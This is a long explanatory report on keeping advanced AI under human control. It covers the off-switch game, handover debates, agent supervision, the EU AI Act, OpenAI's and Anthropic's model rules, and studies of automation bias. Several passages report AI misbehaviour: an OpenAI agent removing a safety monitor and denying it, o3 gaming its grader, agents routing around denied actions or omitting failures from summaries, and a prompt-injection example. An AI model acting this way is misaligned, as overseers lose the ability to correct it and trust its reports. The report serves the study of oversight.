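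The off switch would still exist, but using it would mean a larger loss. In the game, switching the system off is worth 0. Suppose the company that used AI to delete files now relies on it for everything, so that switching it off loses 15 points. Even a perfect person would then have to accept a loss of 15 to prevent a loss of 20. Asking would be worth 7.5 points instead of 9, only slightly more than the 7 from acting at once. If switching it off lost more than 20 points, a sensible person would let even the harmful deletion go ahead.

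Some people in the AI industry conclude that human control cannot last. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this a "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture in October 2026 and urged his audience to reject it. According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he explained that people share this view because the outcome seems inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball was expressing his own views rather than OpenAI's, according to a note to the published lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026).

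Ball's distinction matters because a correct prediction that people will lose control would not show that they should lose it. The prediction is also uncertain, since it assumes that nobody changes the rules of competition. If the law required every insurer to have a person review certain decisions, no insurer would lose customers to a rival that skipped the review. Such a rule would be harder to enforce between countries, because they have no common government.

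### The case for not building it

If nobody could control a superintelligence, the safety argument would instead imply that it should not be built, because no other way to avoid the danger would remain. Developers would still be unable to verify its goals and its harm could still be irreversible, but an off switch would offer no protection.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building it with anything like current methods is human extinction. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) adds that the builders would not get what they want. In *Chapter 8* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he describes AGI as "power-absorbing rather than power-granting".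 On this view, a country that won the race to superintelligence would lose control to its own machine.

Aguirre would prohibit runaway development towards superintelligence, but not all general-purpose AI, and would have strong institutions manage the powerful systems that already exist. Because the only known way to build such systems takes enormous computation, he would enforce the rules through specialised chips. The chips could be licensed for a limited amount of computing, and a system running on them would stop unless someone renewed the licence. Unlike in the off-switch game, the machine would stop if people did nothing, so its cooperation would matter much less. The plan would become harder to enforce if developers learned to build dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

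Not building superintelligence would also mean giving up whatever good it could do, such as finding treatments for diseases. A country that stopped alone might only let another build it first, so Aguirre thinks governments would need agreements with one another.

Some people take a position between a ban and a race. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that developers should not train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control. This condition could be nearly as restrictive as a ban. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no current approach, on its own, has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. If he is right, nobody could honestly make that case today unless several approaches worked much better together.

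### The case for handing over control

Other people accept that humans could lose control but think this might be good. In their view, often called handoverism, people should entrust humanity's future to a superintelligence once they have good reason to believe it is benevolent. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) discusses a version from the writer Scott Alexander. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would let it choose the direction for itself and humanity, perhaps with the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit".

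The argument for handing control to AI is that human government has produced wars, famines and a great deal of avoidable disease, and that a system wiser and kinder than any government could prevent much of this. Every year of human rule would then have victims whom the system could have saved. Some people support handover only because they fear something worse. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everybody dying.

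Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, though this is an impression and not a survey result (cited in Williams, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied that he or the company supports handover, but Williams rejects the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Mowshowitz finds the accusation uncharitable, arguing that everyone who uses an AI agent already gives it some power to decide.

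It is hard to see how people could confirm that a superintelligence was benevolent. A system that had learned to please its graders would look benevolent in every test it recognised as a test. If people trusted it wrongly, they would find out only after giving up the power to correct the mistake. Mowshowitz also dislikes handing over control but has found no alternative that is stable and no worse, apart from not building superintelligence at all.

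If people could somehow verify that a system was benevolent, the safety argument would no longer count against handing over control, but the other two arguments would still apply. Teslo asks where most of humanity would have consented to such a regime, and what democracy would mean once people lived comfortably in a civilisation they no longer directed. A worldwide vote might settle consent for the people who voted, but not for their grandchildren, who could not reverse the decision.

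The disagreement is then about how much self-government matters. Few people would let millions die of a curable disease to keep a committee in charge of research, but most would also refuse permanent guardianship in exchange for a slightly higher income. In cases between these, people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to hand over control. Handing control to a benevolent system might also be less drastic than it sounds. If people value making their own choices, a system that cared about what they value would leave many of those choices to them, though only for as long as it continued to allow it.

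### From human origin to human authority

None of these arguments relies on the fact that AI learned from people. Even if human thought is the foundation of AI, that alone does not show that humans have the right to direct it. The conclusion needs a further premise, such as that whoever supplies the material for a mind or machine has authority over it.

That premise is false as a general rule. Children learn their language and many of their beliefs from their parents, who lose their authority when the children grow up. A surgeon who learned everything from textbooks would not have to take orders from the people who wrote them. If authority came from supplying the material, it would belong to the millions of people whose writing trained the models, and most of them have no say in what AI companies do. It would also shrink as models learned more from automatic checks, just when oversight became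 more necessary.

A potter has authority over a pot that a parent lacks over an adult child, because the pot has no interests of its own. Human origin could therefore support human authority if AI systems are tools with no claims that limit what their makers may do with them. Leo XIV holds that they are such tools, because they have no experiences and do not feel joy or pain. But on this view, what matters is that people made the system and that it is a tool, which would be equally true of AlphaZero, even though it learned without any human games.

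Leo XIV also offers a better argument that AI's human origin justifies human control, based on responsibility instead of ownership. He argues that because human beings develop AI, its future depends on their choices, so they have a responsibility to guide it, change it and, when necessary, refuse to use it. Someone who keeps a dangerous dog must be able to restrain it, whether or not they bred or trained it, and nobody can fairly be held responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. The argument also assumes that people who create a serious danger must keep the ability to control it. This is much easier to defend than a right based on having supplied the training data, and it places the heaviest duty on the companies that decide to build the systems. It would apply equally to a machine that had learned nothing from people.

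## How people supervise AI systems in use

People can supervise an AI agent by setting limits before it starts, checking or interrupting it while it works, and reviewing or undoing the result. Most organisations don't have nearly enough time to check everything, so they must decide which mistakes they most need to catch and when.

### One task from instruction to result

Suppose an online shop can only refund orders in full, and an engineer asks an agent to change the payment software so that it can also make partial refunds. The agent has to read the existing code, write new code, change the database that records payments, and run tests.

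The engineer first decides what the agent can reach. They can put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a copy of the code and a database of invented customers, so that it cannot refund a real person by mistake. The drawback, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that someone has to reconfigure the sandbox for each new capability the agent needs.

Limited access also protects the shop from attackers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before testing, using a program that secretly steals data. An automated check might fail to flag that step, but the program can't steal card numbers that the agent has no access to. If the engineer later gives the agent access to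 the real records for one test, they should be able to withdraw it afterwards. Most commercial agents give users this continuing control, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that few systems in the research literature let users edit or withdraw a permission.

Many agents can then present a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, a programming agent, stops for approval of its plan and stops again when it submits the finished code. At the first stop, the engineer might notice that the plan also includes refunding delivery charges, and can correct this with one sentence.

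While it works, the agent may also ask for permission to take individual actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that these requests can be hard to judge because users must infer consequences such as spending or deletion from technical names that do not describe them. For example, a command called "update payments" could change the test database or the real one. A refusal can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools let users specify whether they are denying one action or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, the agent may look for another way to do what the user wanted to prevent.

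The engineer can also read the log of what the agent has done and interrupt the agent if something looks wrong. But the log may be too long to follow, and the agent's own summary may leave out a failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) therefore recommends checking the agent's summaries against the raw log. Interrupting the agent halfway through a database change is also risky, because some payments may be in the new format and others in the old one. Stopping safely means finishing the current step or undoing its partial changes.

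When the agent has finished, the engineer can read the changed lines, test an awkward case such as a refund larger than the original payment, and release the new version to a few customers first. If it fails, they can restore the old code within minutes, but the effects of the failure are harder to undo. The shop would have to ask customers to return money it had refunded twice, and it could not take back leaked card numbers. Approval is therefore most useful just before the agent does something irreversible.

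### What each kind of review costs

A person in the loop approves each action before the agent takes it. A person on the loop watches the agent act and can intervene. In after-the-fact review, someone examines the finished work.

| | In the loop | On the loop | After the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent waits for every answer | None unless someone intervenes | None during the work, though the release may have to wait |
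| Cost | Grows with the number of actions | Someone's attention for as long as the agent runs | Depends on the size of the finished change |
| Harm it can prevent | Any harm the person recognises in time, including irreversible harm | Harm that builds up more slowly than the person reacts | Harm that people can still reverse, or that begins only after release |

Approving every action soon becomes impractical. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, the review takes

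$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 30}{3{,}600} \approx 16.7 \text{ hours}$$

Reviewing the agent's actions would take more than two people working eight-hour days without a break. Ten such agents would need 21 reviewers. With only one reviewer, the agent could take at most 960 actions in an eight-hour day, however fast it was.

The shop could save time by checking only irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that these made up 0.8 percent of the actions that agents took through the company's public programming interface. At that rate, 16 of the 2,000 actions would need approval, and a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would finish in under three hours. But someone has to identify the right 16. Editing one line of a settings file is easy to reverse, but if that line connects the test system to real accounts, the next test refund will pay out real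 money.

Watching the agent takes less work than approving each step, but how well it works depends on how quickly the person reacts. Suppose the new software pays every refund twice and the shop makes 30 refunds a minute. Someone who needs ten minutes to notice the fault and stop it cannot prevent the first 300 duplicate payments. If the agent started deleting a database, which might take a second, they would have no chance of stopping it.

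After-the-fact review suits most of the programming in this example, because new code does not affect customers until the shop releases it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together, which makes related actions easier to evaluate. They also suggest using automatic checks for properties that require no judgement. For example, a program can confirm that no refund exceeds the original payment, leaving the engineer to consider whether the refund policy makes sense.

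### How often people approve, interrupt or let agents run

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which can see how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. In its February 2026 study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

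Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. The figures fit this explanation, but the study acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. The data also can't show whether anybody was watching during the other 91 percent of turns. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Much of this is ordinary management, and a supervisor could do it well and still miss a dangerous action.

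The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, so it does not prevent mistakes the agent makes confidently.

Anthropic's data on other companies' agents suggest that people supervise difficult work less closely. Claude classified the actions and found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. The overall figure was 73 percent, which is an upper limit because Claude sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results. Supervision may work differently in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

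A second set of figures, from August 2026, suggests that users give many approvals with little scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests to take single actions but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. The high approval rate does not prove that users weren't paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because it is dangerous. Users' settings are better evidence that they found the requests tiresome. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

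Anthropic responded by making an automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In the company's tests, the check caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Willison agrees that it is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of how well it resists attacks.

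Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. In the refund example, the agent could do most of its work under the automated check, but the engineer should review the release.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Developers can build these measures into the product or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out. The table lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, using software that ranks job applicants as an example.

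| Duty under Article 14 | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A recruiter knows that the software handles career breaks badly, and notices when it starts rejecting nearly everyone over 50 |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong | The recruiter reads some applications before seeing their ranks |
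| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 means an applicant outranked 80 percent of the others, not that they have an 80 percent chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter interviews somebody the software ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | The recruiter halts a faulty run before it sends any rejection letters |

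Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

For other systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. This is close to Anthropic's recommendation that rules focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The company argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the time needed to review every action supports its argument. Mitchell and colleagues raise a different objection: governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little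 about whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it cannot ensure that they have enough time.

The high-risk category has two main groups. The first covers sensitive uses, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and border management. The second covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. An agent that edits a shop's payment software probably belongs to neither group. An AI system that judges whether the shop's customers are creditworthy would normally belong to the first.

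Article 14 does not apply yet. The first group was due to comply from August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, delayed the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators wanted the technical standards that explain how to comply to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which reported their provisional deal in May.

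### What developers ask of the models

Developers also try to train models to cooperate with the people overseeing them. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, but must remain "faithful to human intent and oversight".

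OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. Its root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then those of the user. If a shop builds a customer service assistant and tells it never to reveal other people's orders, a customer cannot override that instruction. Defaults come last, and the model can drop them when the context makes clear that the user wants something else.

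The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec added a root rule about oversight, which 日本時事新聞 describes in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing it with the August version. The model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or stop it. It must not directly or indirectly hide relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring, and the same applies to people's control over future models. It should accept that its judgement may be wrong even when it is confident, and raise any disagreement with a decision through legitimate channels where they exist. The August version already included a rule against making shutdown avoidance a goal, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

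OpenAI also limits when a model may refuse an instruction. Its *Model Spec* (2025) said that models should obey users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or a safer kind of answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. The new version of the spec keeps this approach. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) says that a model can help a user reconsider an angry email but must not act on a guess about what the user would choose after thinking it over.

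Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's own ethical judgement. It still asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other values during the current period of AI development, in case imperfect training has given it harmful values. The constitution says Claude may act like a conscientious objector and openly refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, even if the instruction comes from Anthropic. But Claude should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained.

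Mowshowitz says OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. Suppose the shop's manager tells an agent to make the new refund option hard to find, and this is legal. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's model could warn that customers may feel cheated, but it would normally do as the manager asked unless the request fell into a forbidden category. Claude would have more freedom to decide that the harm was serious enough to refuse, although its constitution also discourages unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's approach makes refusals easier to predict, but may lead a model to help with a harmful request that no category covers. Anthropic's approach lets Claude refuse such a request, but depends on Claude judging it well.

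The companies agree more closely about stopping. If the manager tells either agent to stop, it should, even if it is sure that stopping is a mistake. Refusing a job leaves the manager free to get it done another way, whereas resisting a stop command takes the decision away from people.

### The limits of written rules

A written rule describes the behavior a developer wants, but training may not produce it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before publishing the new version, the company revealed a case in which an OpenAI agent took out a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. The new oversight rule forbids both actions, but an agent that breaks the rule by removing a monitor may also break it by denying the removal.

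Tests cannot fully settle whether a model has learned such a rule because, like the late versions of o3, it may just be doing what its grader rewards. To address this, the Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. According to 日本時事新聞, this is meant to make behaviour consistent across training, testing and real use, so that the measurements are reliable. But this is also a written rule, and a model could learn to follow it only during tests.

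Rules also need interpretation. A model that must obey authorised people has to work out who they are, and an attacker can fake a message from the chief engineer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases.

For these reasons, the shop should use permissions to enforce as many of its rules as it can. An agent with no access to the shop's bank account cannot send money from it, whether or not the agent has learned to follow the rules.

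## How well people catch AI mistakes

A person who reviews an AI system's work can prevent harm only if they notice a mistake, know better than the system, have time to check, and are free to overrule it. A junior doctor may find nothing wrong with an AI's report on a scan because they have never seen the disease it missed. A senior doctor may recognise the disease but have forty more reports to read that morning, or work for a hospital that requires them to justify in writing every disagreement with the software.

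Reviewing is also harder when mistakes are rare. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the harmful reports but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| Total | about 58 | about 942 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 58 alarms, or 14 percent, are right. The review is still useful, because it cuts the number of harmful reports that get through from 10 to 2. But a hospital that judged reviewers by overall accuracy would rank this reviewer, who is right about 95 percent of the reports, below someone who approved every report without reading it and was right about 99 percent.

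If the AI improves until only one report in 1,000 is harmful, the same reviewer still raises about 51 alarms, and on average fewer than one of them is right. People whose alarms are nearly always false tend to raise fewer, so they also catch fewer real mistakes. In several recent experiments, reviewers caught far fewer than 80 percent of the mistakes to begin with.

### People with AI compared with either alone

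*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of them tested older, specialised AI rather than language models. To compare such different experiments, the paper used Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. If g is 0.5, the average score in the better group is higher than about 69 percent of the scores in the other group.

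On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time at two different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and people with AI 69 percent, so adding people made the AI's results worse. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, the combination beat the better of the two when people were stronger (g = 0.46) and fell short of it when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Organisations often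 adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff, and review by those staff is least likely to improve the results on such tasks.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an October 2026 update by the same researchers, covers only generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The margins of error of the two analyses overlap, so this gap may not have grown, but better AI has not closed it. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some of the data may be wrong.

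These averages are not enough to decide whether a hospital should keep its reviewers. The hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better. Average accuracy usually counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. A reviewer who gets three easy answers wrong but stops one fatal dose may be well worth having, as the off-switch game also suggested.

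### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers plant the mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

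*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that used a real language model. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, so training of this kind is not enough protection. However, the trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the difference may have arisen because one group had good advice on only half of its cases, rather than because the bad advice misled anyone.

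Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by having doctors answer each question alone first. The 46 dermatology physicians, from 21 countries, then saw an answer from a system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with its sources, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

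The sources strongly influenced which answers the doctors gave up. When a doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one did. Doctors were also more than twice as likely to accept correct advice when they thought a source supported it. Because the doctors judged this support themselves, the wrong answers that seemed supported may have been more plausible to begin with. Even so, a hospital could not rely on its doctors to reject a wrong answer that came with a convincing reference.

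Results from systems that make few mistakes are less alarming. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI model called PulmoFoundation. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted the wrong prediction and became less accurate as a result in only 12 of those. The harm from automation bias depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how people respond, but trials with planted errors measure only how people respond.

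*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another trial in real clinics, found no signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

### Programmers who review AI code

Code is a useful test of oversight because researchers can plant a fault and see where the review fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks provided but broke one of the requirements. Although the researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects,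 or 39 percent. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases.

One task was to calculate how much a club member owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the fault, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects.

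| Stage of review | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did anything beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop came between the first two stages, where people checked the wrong things, for example by asking the agent to "check" its own code. Nearly all of them did some checking, so a manager who looked only for that would have thought them diligent.

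Knowledge and time both seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although they probably spent some of the extra time on repairs. One participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant, so people might do better with real software. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports similar habits among 17 experienced developers interviewed for the study, who had difficulty reviewing agent-written code and in some cases treated passed tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

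Reviewers can also be too suspicious of AI work. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for a security flaw, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the repairs and let them choose again. Most ignored this, but participants showed some tendency to switch to the supposedly human repair. A reviewer with this bias rejects good AI work without necessarily catching more mistakes.

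### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

A reviewer whose judgment is better than the AI's today may lose that advantage after years of relying on it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,443 patients at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. All had colonoscopies without AI, in the three months either before or after the centres introduced it.

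Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. If the patients were otherwise alike, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more people out of every 1,000. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the decline, so the true effect could be small or very large.

The study was observational and compared different patients at different times. Budzyń and colleagues found that the decline remained after they accounted for age and sex, but a change in workload or in which patients had AI could still explain part of it. The study also does not identify what the doctors did differently. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the result surprised Romańczyk, who speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning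 and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal" about this kind of AI.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make the problem worse and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency when they have to take over. Constant approval requests and long logs also make it harder to stay alert.

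They add that training could reinforce the damage. Suppose a tired engineer approves whatever comes with a short, confident summary, and the developer treats these approvals as evidence of good work. Training would then make the agent write more such summaries, which would further discourage careful reading. The agent could exploit the engineer's tiredness to earn a higher score, even if nobody intended this.

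One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for a user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Their paper reports no experiment and relies partly on developers' accounts of their own experience and on studies of other kinds of automation. They describe the training loop as a possibility. Overseeing AI doesn't always make people worse at it, at least in the short term. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent.

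### Green's case against oversight rules

Poor review may be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some require officials to use their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

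An official who approves everything can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. Police in London thought that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake. They often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI critically and still did worse with flawed advice. The same difficulty applies to the EU's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias.

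Green's second criticism is that these policies make faulty systems look safe. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment program, when sentencing offenders, as long as they also used their own judgement. It upheld the sentence in that case, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that a court worried about the program's accuracy should have examined that directly.

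The reviewer may also take the blame for other people's decisions. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to put the system into use.

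Green opposes removing the human reviewers and letting algorithms decide alone, and would instead require agencies to justify each system in writing before using it, provide evidence that people can oversee it, and obtain public approval. Green's evidence predates today's language models, and newer medical trials give more reason to think AI advice can improve people's decisions. The argument about blame does not depend on that evidence, because even if reviewers caught most mistakes, an agency could still use them to avoid answering for adopting a bad system.

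### Measures that researchers have tested

Warning reviewers about individual answers has helped in at least one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians with AI training who assessed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because the trial tested these features together, it is unclear which of them helped. Three models from different companies supplied the ratings, and a mistake that all three shared could get a green light. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing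 an AI system's confidence, so the details of the warning probably matter.

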